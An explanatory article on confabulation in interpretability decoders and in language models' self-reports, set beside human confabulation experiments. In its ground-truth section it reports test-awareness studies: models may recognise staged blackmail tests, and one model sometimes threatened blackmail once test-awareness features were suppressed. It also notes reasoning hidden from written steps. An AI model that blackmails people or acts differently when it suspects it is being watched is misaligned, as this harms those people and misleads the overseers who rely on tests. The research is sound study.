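# Confabulation in learned decoders and in language models' reports about themselves

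## Two ways to put a model's internal state into words

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude take in and produce text, but in between they work only with numbers. Researchers have two ways to get a description in ordinary language of what a model was doing when it gave an answer. They can train a second language model to translate the numbers into text, or they can ask the first model about itself. Both methods produce fluent, specific prose, but sometimes that prose is confabulation, meaning that it appears to describe the model's internal state but is based on what is plausible rather than on that state.

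Interest in such descriptions has grown as models' visible output has come to reveal less about how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models now do more of their processing outside their written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. Anyone who monitors such a model by reading its written steps will miss the steps it didn't write down.

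### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, so a sentence of twelve tokens becomes twelve lists. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list by mixing in information from earlier tokens and by doing further computation on that list alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

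The lists in the middle are the model's activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes them as vectors that represent the current context, and uses the standard name "residual stream" for the representation that passes from one layer to the next. A single activation is the list at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers each, so a 100-token prompt produces 8,000 activations containing about 65 million numbers in total.

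No engineer chose what any of these numbers stands for. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the weights that govern each layer's computation, to improve its predictions, but it doesn't produce an explanation of what the numbers represent.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of neurons, small units that read from the residual stream and add something back to it. If every neuron had one meaning, a person could decode the model's internal state by listing the active neurons and looking up their meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives three observations that turned researchers away from this approach: a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change between layers, and a single fact seems to involve many neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny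 language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a further obstacle. Even if researchers had a perfect list of a model's concepts, those concepts would still share the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them fully apart.

Recent work disputes some of this pessimism. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it, and found it contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. But the number of neurons involved remains a problem. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest model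 in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron is understandable, a reader still has to turn thousands of small contributions at every token into a statement such as "the model takes this user for a Russian speaker".

### Steering vectors

Directions in the residual stream have proved easier to work with than single numbers. Many broad features of a model's behaviour, such as sentiment or the tendency to refuse a request, correspond roughly to straight lines through the space of possible activations. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard recipe for finding one. A researcher collects two matched sets of responses that differ in the behaviour of interest, records the activations at a given layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

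$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

What the two sets have in common largely cancels out, and the remainder, $v$, is the steering vector. The sets can be very small. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an early case where researchers subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and used the result to shift the sentiment of a model's text.

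To steer a model, the researcher adds the vector to its activations while it runs:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The model's parameters don't change. Later layers process the altered activation like any other, which changes the probabilities for the next token and therefore the text. If the researcher repeats the addition at every token, the effect continues through the whole response. The method is unreliable because the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, depending on the activation it is added to and the computation that follows. At high strengths, the model's answers also become incoherent.

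Steering vectors also let an experimenter put a known concept into a model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of several Claude models, the researchers gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread", recorded the activation just before the answer began, and subtracted the average activation for other words. The difference represented that word. They then added this vector during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed anything. These experiments, called concept injection, help in studying confabulation because they are among the few in which someone outside the model knows part of what a correct report should contain.

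### The learned decoder

A learned decoder is a language model trained to turn the activations of another model, the target, into text. It usually starts as a copy of the target. Researchers insert one or more of the target's activations at positions where the decoder would normally process a token, but they don't give it the text the target was reading. One type of decoder, the activation oracle, also receives a question and answers it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the usual training tasks: answering questions from a conversational dataset, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the words before or after the point where the activation was taken. The correct answers in these tasks come from the target's text or instructions, because nobody has a list of correct answers about the activations themselves. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025)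 found that oracles could also answer questions quite different from these tasks. They trained a target model to play Taboo, a game in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it, and an oracle could name the word from the target's activations.

The other main type, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a single activation in a few short passages and a second model to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description scores highly if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The score does not measure whether the description's sentences are true. Each decoder also covers only a small part of the target's processing. Neuronpedia's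 public demonstration, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), offers one decoder for layer 53 of a Llama model and another for layer 41 of a Gemma model, with a warning that the explanations can be incorrect.

### The self-report

A self-report is what the target model writes when someone asks it about its own states, reasons or dispositions. The input is the conversation so far, ending with the question. While the model processes the question, its layers can also draw on the activations they computed for earlier tokens, so it has a possible route to its own past states, and to many more of them than a decoder receives. The model produces the report token by token, like any other text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text and then train it further to act as an assistant. Neither stage usually compares what the model writes about itself with its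 activations. But the training text includes people describing their thoughts, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness* points out that a model can learn from these examples how introspection sounds, whether or not it can introspect.

Some self-reports do depend on the model's internal state. In an experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, they found an internal pattern linked to the word "soccer". When they replaced it with an equally strong "rugby" pattern, Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby. This is a fairly easy case because the researchers had identified these patterns by their tendency to make Claude say particular words later. The "rugby" pattern will therefore tend to produce an answer containing "rugby", even if the model has no separate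 representation of what it was thinking about. Questions about motives or suspicions require longer answers, and the experiment doesn't show how far those answers depend on the internal state in the same way.

### The ground-truth problem

No one can read activations to check a description of them, as a bilingual reader can check a translation against the original. A report's claims about the text the model was processing are still easy to check. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a decoder attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it, which a reader can confirm by looking at the text. There is no comparable record for checking a claim that the model suspected something or had settled on a plan, and a true claim of this kind can have exactly the same wording as an invented one.

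One of Anthropic's safety tests illustrates the difficulty. Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test checks whether Claude will blackmail him. In one run that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning never hinted that the situation might be staged. The decoder's account of Claude's activations, however, included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that is correct, the good behaviour is weaker evidence of how Claude would act in a real situation. But the decoder is also a language model, and the scenario would look contrived to most readers, so the decoder may have supplied the suspicion itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a decoder could in principle draw inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes. Anthropic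 similarly warns that activation oracles might, in the worst case, confabulate plausible guesses.

Suppose a researcher instead asks Claude whether the preceding transcript was an evaluation. Claude might answer that the setup looked artificial. That could be a report of a suspicion it had at the time, or a conclusion it reached only when asked a leading question with the whole transcript available. Claude might also reply that it took the situation at face value, which could be true, a guess about itself, or dishonest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the decoder for two reasons. They speculate that it has less material for fresh inferences because it sees only a single activation, and they suggest that its training may reward it for encoding the activation fully even where the target would conceal something.

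Researchers can partly check a report by changing the model's internal state and seeing whether the report changes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test transcripts with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and added steering vectors representing awareness of being tested. The decoder's mentions of testing generally rose and fell as they expected. This is decent evidence that the decoder picks up something relevant, but it only concerns the direction of change across many transcripts and can't confirm a particular sentence about a particular run. The researchers also note that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

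Anthropic has stronger evidence, from a different model and a different tool, that a state of this kind can affect behaviour. In a similar blackmail scenario, patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it had written anything. The model normally never threatened blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did when Anthropic switched off the patterns related to testing. This reasonably suggests that models can detect that a scene is staged and act on it, but it doesn't show whether a given verbal account of that state is correct.

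A researcher may learn little about a model's internal state even from a correct account. A model can truthfully describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, without using any information about its internal state. Similarly, a decoder can be right because it recovers the target's input text from the activation and then answers from that text. Either answer would have been the same if the internal state in question had been different.

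When the correct answer is unknown, researchers can compare a decoder's output with the model's self-report. A match is good evidence that both describe something real if their errors have unrelated causes. But if both fill gaps with whatever the context makes likely, they can agree on the same invention. This could easily happen with a scenario that looks staged to everyone.

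## Confabulation in people: what the experiments showed

Doctors and psychologists have studied confabulation in people for more than a century. In some experiments, the researchers knew more about the causes of the participants' behavior than the participants did, so they could check their explanations. Researchers can rarely check a language model's account of itself this way.

### Memory loss and denial of illness

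Psychiatrists began using the word in this sense around 1900, mainly for the false memories of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome. In this condition, a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking, damages brain regions needed to form new memories. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital may tell a doctor that he went to the office yesterday and then had dinner with his brother. He believes what he says, and the story may be partly true of an earlier time in his life.

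Gaps in memory can't be the whole explanation for confabulation, because many people with severe memory loss say that they don't remember. Patients who confabulate probably also have trouble checking whether an answer that comes to mind is a real memory of the period in question. *Refining our understanding of Choice Blindness* (2015) describes the view that people confabulate when their memory has a gap as still current, and cites a work from 1901 as an early statement of it.

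Other patients are wrong about their present condition. A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse the left arm, and some patients then insist that the arm works. If a doctor asks such a patient to raise it, she may say that she has just done so, or that the arm is tired. Neurologists call this lack of awareness of one's own illness anosognosia. A few people blinded by damage to the brain's visual areas also deny that they are blind. They may describe a room they can't see and blame poor lighting when they walk into the furniture.

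### Split-brain patients

The corpus callosum is a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. *A little history goes a long way* notes that patients seem remarkably normal once they have recovered from the operation. The effects show up when an experimenter gives information to one hemisphere at a time. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives input from the opposite side of the visual field, so a picture flashed briefly on the patient's left reaches only the right hemisphere. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere.

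Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this arrangement in the 1970s. In their best-known case, which *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* retells, a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a picture of a snow scene. He then had to choose cards that went with what he had seen, and he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the experimenter asked why, he replied, "Oh, that's simple," and explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

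The patient could see which cards he was pointing to, and his left hemisphere had information about the claw but not about the snow, which was the reason he pointed to the shovel. He therefore explained the chicken correctly and the shovel incorrectly, but he gave both explanations together. *Creative brains* stresses that he could have said "I don't know" but didn't.

In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga described P.S., a patient with extensive language skills in both hemispheres. His brain still held information that wasn't available for speech. They concluded that each hemisphere appeared to have mental properties that deserve to be called conscious. If so, one part of a person can confabulate about a choice that another part understands.

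Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constructs explanations for whatever the person does or notices. *Creative brains* describes it as a pattern completer that can't tolerate uncertainty. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* extends the idea to people with right-hemisphere damage, proposing that they may lack self-awareness because the damage disconnects that hemisphere from the interpreter.

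The evidence for a compulsion to explain is mixed, however. *Split-Brain*, a review of this research, describes a patient called Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. The separation between the hemispheres also seems less complete than the early experiments suggested. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in the visual field, and can respond in words or with either hand. This makes it harder to say exactly what the speaking hemisphere knew in the shovel case. It doesn't refute that case, because detecting that something appeared on the left is much less than recognising a snow scene.

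A larger limitation is that these patients had unusual brains. The shovel case shows that a person can produce a fluent explanation without the relevant information. In a healthy brain, that information can cross between hemispheres, so the explanation might be based on it.

### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that healthy people also explain their behaviour without access to its causes. They varied one detail of a situation, measured whether it changed what people did on average, and then asked people whether it had affected them.

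In the most famous example, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer surveyors and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. A test of four different nightgowns with 378 people also showed a preference for the right-hand end. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the position effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people with the smell of the garments. They suggested that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first items they see.

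The shoppers' answers may not have been as wrong as they look. Someone who said she chose the last pair for its knit may have accurately described how the knit looked to her, without knowing that seeing it last had made it look better. Nisbett and Wilson concede a similar point, that the detail they varied may have been one necessary cause among several, so people could be right that something else mattered more. They also accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

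Other experiments are harder to explain in this way. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenter suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that this was probably so. But their reports didn't match the real effects. For some words no one reported any influence, and for others the number of people who reported an influence was more than twice the number the pairs could have affected.

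In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, people misidentified what had helped them solve a problem. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

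People can also report influences that don't exist. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the passage's impact.

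Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations because they expected people to get them wrong, so the experiments can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson often misjudged the situations too. Most of the details they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant did influence people.

### The observer comparison

A person might have some access to the causes of her behaviour but misread them, so errors alone don't show where her explanation comes from. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders who knew only a description of the situation. If access to the causes contributes anything, the people who made the judgements should be more accurate than the outsiders.

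In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied whether the readers expected to meet the applicant and whether the file mentioned each of four details: that she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each of the five factors had affected each rating. Outside observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much they liked her.

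The results are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' accounts closely resembled the observers' guesses, whether or not the accounts were accurate. For intelligence, the readers did very well and the observers did slightly better, with guesses that correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. For the other three qualities, Nisbett and Wilson report that the observers were about as inaccurate as the readers.

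Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were using the same shared theories about what causes what. A person who has to explain her own behaviour asks herself, in effect, what would plausibly make someone behave that way. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light changed. Others come from culture, experience, or a loose association between the supposed cause and the effect. Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked only that his worst enemies hadn't been there. His explanation could well be correct, but an outsider could have given the same one.

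This led them to propose a stricter test of awareness, in which a correct explanation counts only if it is more accurate than one from an observer who has only a general description of the situation. Their claim was about the processes that produce judgements and behaviour. They did not deny that people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, including what they are paying attention to, feeling and intending. Researchers have offered a similar explanation for some language models' answers about injected concepts.

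Critics disputed both the experiments and the conclusion drawn from them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that people may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted. It also objects that a match between participants' and observers' answers can't settle whether participants had access to their own thought processes. This objection has force because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If a reader correctly noticed that academic credentials had raised her estimate of the applicant's intelligence, an observer would probably have predicted the same effect from common sense.

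The three low correlations in the last column of the table are therefore the more informative results, because there the readers matched the observers and both were wrong. But each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail in the file. With so few pairs, the measured correlation could be as low as 0.14 even if the true one were strongly positive. Other critics reanalysed the data, objected to the statistical tests and found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. Comparing people with observers is still a good test in principle, but this experiment doesn't show that inner access contributes nothing.

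### Choice blindness

Comparing group averages also can't show that any particular person's explanation was false. Most shoppers who chose the stockings on the right may have been influenced by position, but a few would have chosen that pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick.

The experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. Some people had two seconds to choose, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. Three of these times, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph of the other face instead.

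Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The remaining 118 went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and the less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27% at the time. Counting everything people picked out in interviews afterwards, the overall detection rate was at most 26%. The researchers then described a swapping experiment to those who had noticed nothing and asked whether they would have spotted the trick, and 84% said they would.

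Some explanations were certainly false, because they mentioned something that only the substitute face had. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might say that he picked her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the substitute photograph looked solemn, so at least some people retained something of their original choice. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties and chose one, then were secretly given the other to sample while they explained their choice. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two varieties were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

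Johansson and colleagues found that people's explanations of swapped choices were so similar to their explanations of unswapped ones that the latter might be suspect too. On what they call a radical reading, confabulation is normal and truthful reports need a special argument. The similarity does not establish this, because people can describe real and invented reasons in much the same style, and the experiment could not show whether the explanations of unswapped choices were true.

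### Better interviews and silent detection

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people failed to detect the swaps because no one had helped them recall their choices. They repeated the face experiment with 30 people. After two of each person's three swapped choices, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked for an explanation as before. After the other swapped choice, the experimenter laid the photograph face down and interviewed the person at length before handing it over.

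The interviewer began by asking the person to return to the moment of choosing, and to hear the question and see the two faces again. The interviewer then went through that moment step by step, asking what the person had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why. If the person drifted into general justifications, the interviewer led them back to the particular choice. The person turned the photograph over only at the end, after 17 to 45 minutes.

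People detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews and 33% without them. The sample is small, and the paper gives the number of interviewed choices as both 24 and 25. The 80% includes swaps that people identified only when questioned at the end of the experiment. After an interview, and despite the long delay, people noticed 32% of the swaps as soon as they turned the photograph over, compared with 10% without an interview.

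The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have unintentionally given this away. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that they checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, and that adding a second experimenter would have changed the trick. The interview also changed the order of events. In the ordinary version, people explained their choice with the wrong face in front of them, and Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that these people simply commented on what they saw. Interviewed people described the original face before they saw the substitute, so it is hard to separate the effect of skilled questioning from the effect of keeping the wrong photograph out of sight.

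Their finding is good evidence that people often remember a choice but don't consult that memory when asked to justify it. It is weaker evidence against Nisbett and Wilson, who accepted that people have private knowledge of things like which face they chose and that they looked at her eyes first. People can remember these things without knowing what made them prefer her.

More recent work casts doubt on whether people miss the swaps at all. In 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version with 64 people, eight swaps each, and a camera that measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In an experiment with 41 people and colour photographs, participants spoke up about 56% of the swaps. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified most of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. In total, they reported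 or later identified 92% of the swaps. Their pupils widened at both reported and unreported swaps. Many had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

With black-and-white faces, which are closer to those in the original study, the result was less clear. The other 23 people reported about 60% of the swaps, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils still widened at swaps they neither reported nor identified. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise, but it doesn't prove that they consciously noticed the swaps.

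Johansson had earlier rejected the idea that people were just afraid to speak up. He told the British Psychological Society that interviews after his experiment confirmed the effect was real. Vogel, in a Lund University thesis, found that people still miss false outcomes even when told to look for them, which reluctance to complain can't easily explain. Choice blindness therefore seems to be real, but the proportion of people who say nothing about a swap overstates how common it is.

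### What the cases have in common

A person who knowingly invents a reason isn't confabulating, so it matters whether someone missed a swap or noticed it and kept quiet. In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, eight of the ten people who never reported a swap said afterwards that they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. They were going along with what they thought the task was. The Korsakoff patient and the split-brain patient, by contrast, believed their explanations and weren't trying to deceive anyone.

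People who confabulate usually show few signs of doubt, because they believe what they say. Johansson and colleagues had independent raters score people's explanations of real and swapped choices, and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. The explanations were of similar length, and people laughed about equally often. They questioned their own motives in only 5% of explanations of swapped choices. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel certain of an explanation when it has few competitors, comes easily to mind and sounds plausible. A false explanation can meet all three conditions. Everyday experience also does little to correct false explanations. An insomniac who blames stress can nearly always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during his worst week, he can conclude that the stress must have exhausted him.

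Confabulated answers are seldom bizarre. A man who can't remember yesterday describes an ordinary working day, and a shopper praises the knit of a stocking. People base these answers on what is usually true or on what they can see in front of them, so a confabulated explanation can be correct. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, readers were almost perfectly accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were observers who had not read the file.

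## What counts as confabulation in a decoder or a model

If a confabulated answer can be correct, the definition of confabulation can't require falsehood. Several philosophers have reached this conclusion from the human cases, but they disagree about what should replace falsehood. Some of their proposals refer to beliefs and intentions, which a decoder may not have.

### Definitions from philosophy

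The traditional definition comes from work with memory patients. Hirstein, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on confabulation, divides it into three parts: a confabulation is false, is a report, and is about a memory. He finds problems with all three. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who has named the wrong day four times may say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, and this correct answer seems no better founded than the wrong ones. Some patients confabulate without words, for example by adding details to a drawing they are reproducing from memory. Others confabulate about a paralysed arm, which has little to do with memory. A broader definition, "honest lying", covers more of these cases, but it also covers every sincere mistake.

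Hirstein replaces falsehood with a lack of good grounds. By his definition, a person called Jan confabulates if:

1. she makes a claim;
2. she believes it;
3. her thought is ill-grounded;
4. she does not know that it is ill-grounded;
5. she should know that it is;
6. she is confident of the claim.

This list is based on a theory that confabulation requires two failures, one in memory or perception and another in the processes that should catch the resulting error.

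Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, focuses more on healthy people explaining their choices. She defines this kind of confabulation as giving an ill-grounded explanation when the real causes are hidden from introspection or otherwise hard to reach. She imagines three shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. All three say they chose the right-hand pair because it was the brightest, so their words alone don't show who is confabulating. Sylvia did choose it because it looked brightest to her, so her explanation is correct even though the stockings were identical. Roberto chose it because of its position, so he confabulates. Position influenced Swati too, but she thought the interviewer wanted a good reason for the choice, and she wasn't trying to describe its cause.

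Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, objects to Hirstein's requirement that the speaker should know better. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not have discovered the effect of position by introspection, so it is odd to say they should have known about it. Bernecker also points out that a confabulated story can fit well with a person's other beliefs, and some theories of knowledge would then count it as justified.

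On his own causal definition, a person confabulates a memory if what she seems to remember doesn't depend on what she experienced. In his example, Jane is so depressed that she remembers every friendly meeting as unfriendly. She then meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, and remembers her that way. The memory is correct, and the meeting helped cause it, but Jane would have remembered Jennifer as unfriendly even if Jennifer had been friendly.

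Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, thinks a missing causal link to the original experience is too broad a criterion for confabulation. Someone who reads about a forgotten day in her diary and mistakes what she learns for a memory also lacks the right link, but she has a source and isn't making anything up. Michaelian therefore defines confabulation by the unreliability of the process that produces it.

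### A definition for machines

Bernecker's test is the easiest to apply to a language model, because it requires no view about what the model believes. It is also more practical for a model than for a person, since a researcher can change a model's activations and run it again, whereas no one can repeat Jane's meeting with Jennifer acting more kindly.

Belief and sincerity are central to the human concept of confabulation but harder to apply to a decoder. Jefferson (2018) describes everyday confabulations as sincerely believed explanations that are ill-grounded and normally inaccurate. A decoder writes in a confident tone because it learned from text in that tone, so the tone is little evidence of whether it believes anything. Hirstein's fifth condition has no clear equivalent either. He means that a healthy brain would have caught the error, but an invented detail may be a normal result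 of a decoder's training.

Swati's case shows that we still need a way to tell a description from a story. For machines, we can use how people use the output. A model that writes a poem about its feelings at a user's request isn't confabulating, but the same lines might be confabulation if the model gave them in answer to a question about its internal state.

This suggests a working definition. A decoder or model confabulates when its output serves as a description of the target model's internal state, but the content comes from what is plausible and doesn't depend on that state. To test for dependence, a researcher changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, gives the target the same input $x$, and compares the probability of the claim $r$ in the two cases:

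$$P(r \mid s, x) \neq P(r \mid s', x)$$

If the probabilities differ, the claim is grounded to some degree. The input must stay the same because a decoder that only recovers the target's text would also change its answer if the text changed. The change in the state must also be specific, since a large enough disturbance will change almost any output by making it incoherent.

The definition applies to single claims, and one report can contain both grounded and confabulated claims. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers injected a vector for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, and added that it seemed "overly intense". The experiment supports the model's claims about the thought's presence and topic, but the intensity may be an embellishment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*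 (2026) found that detecting an injection and identifying it rely on distinct circuits in different layers, which is another reason to judge these claims separately.

### Truth and grounding

A claim can be true or false, and grounded or not, in any combination. Two studies provide useful examples.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught a target model facts about invented people, shuffled so that a person's name gave no clue to the answers. They then asked about these facts using Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a language model that has not been trained for the task. Patchscopes produced the right favourite sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27% of the time, but almost never the right food or drink. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct answers were due to chance. There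 are few sports and board games, and the method produced one answer per layer and was counted as correct if any of them was right. In another test, they taught the facts to the decoder but not to the target, and the decoder often stated them anyway.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan allow that some of the other steps could loosely correspond to something in the model, but think the account is most likely a complete fabrication.

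| | Grounded | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| True | Decoder: mentions testing more often after researchers add a vector for awareness of being tested. Self-report: Claude reports a thought about shouting after researchers inject "all caps". | Decoder: names an invented person's favourite sport by a lucky guess. Self-report: Claude calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to. |
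| False | Decoder (hypothetical): says "rugby" whenever the target represents soccer, and "soccer" whenever it represents rugby. Self-report: Claude says it meant to write "bread", a word that researchers had put in its mouth. | Decoder: credits the target with facts that only the decoder has learned. Self-report: Gemini says it read its poem aloud. |

False but grounded claims are misreadings. Michaelian discusses a similar distinction in memory, where a person may remember something of an event but get the details wrong. This resembles a visual illusion, while confabulation resembles a hallucination. Researchers can correct a consistent misreading. If they found that a decoder always swapped soccer and rugby, they could swap them back, but they couldn't recover a state from a claim that doesn't depend on it.

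The "bread" example is less clear-cut. The researchers inserted the word into Claude's previous reply, where it made no sense, and Claude normally dismissed it as an accident. When they also injected the concept "bread" into Claude's activations from before that reply, Claude said it had meant to write the word. Claude's report is false as an account of where the word came from, but it depends on the activations. One could argue that the injection gave Claude something like the intention it reported, which would make the report partly true.

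Some ungrounded claims aren't confabulations. Claude's trained answer that it is a transformer is more like what the woman relearns from her diary. A decoder that recovers the target's text and describes it correctly isn't confabulating either, but it starts to when it adds what a reader of that text would probably think and presents this as what the target thought.

### The lucky "apple"

The definition's least intuitive result is that a guess can count as confabulation even when it happens to be right. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can often detect an injected concept without being able to identify it, and that their most common wrong answer is "apple". If a researcher injects "apple" into such a model and it reports a thought about apples, the report is correct but may still be a guess, and therefore confabulation.

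Suppose a model says "apple" after the concept "apple" is injected into its activations. The answer is correct, but if the model would also have said "apple" after an injection of "bread", its identification of the concept is a confabulation. Its claim to have detected something may still be grounded.

A single trial can't settle whether the model was guessing. The injection makes the word "apple" more likely, but the model might have produced it by default anyway. The researcher has to inject other concepts at the same layer and strength and see how often the model names them, because a test that used only "apple" could make a poor ability look excellent. If the model got the concept from its activations in 10% of trials and guessed in the rest, choosing "apple" for three out of four guesses, it would be right in about 78 of 100 trials with "apple", but only 10 of those answers would be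 grounded. In 100 trials with a concept that it never guesses by default, it would be right 10 times, and all of those answers would be grounded.

### What introspection requires

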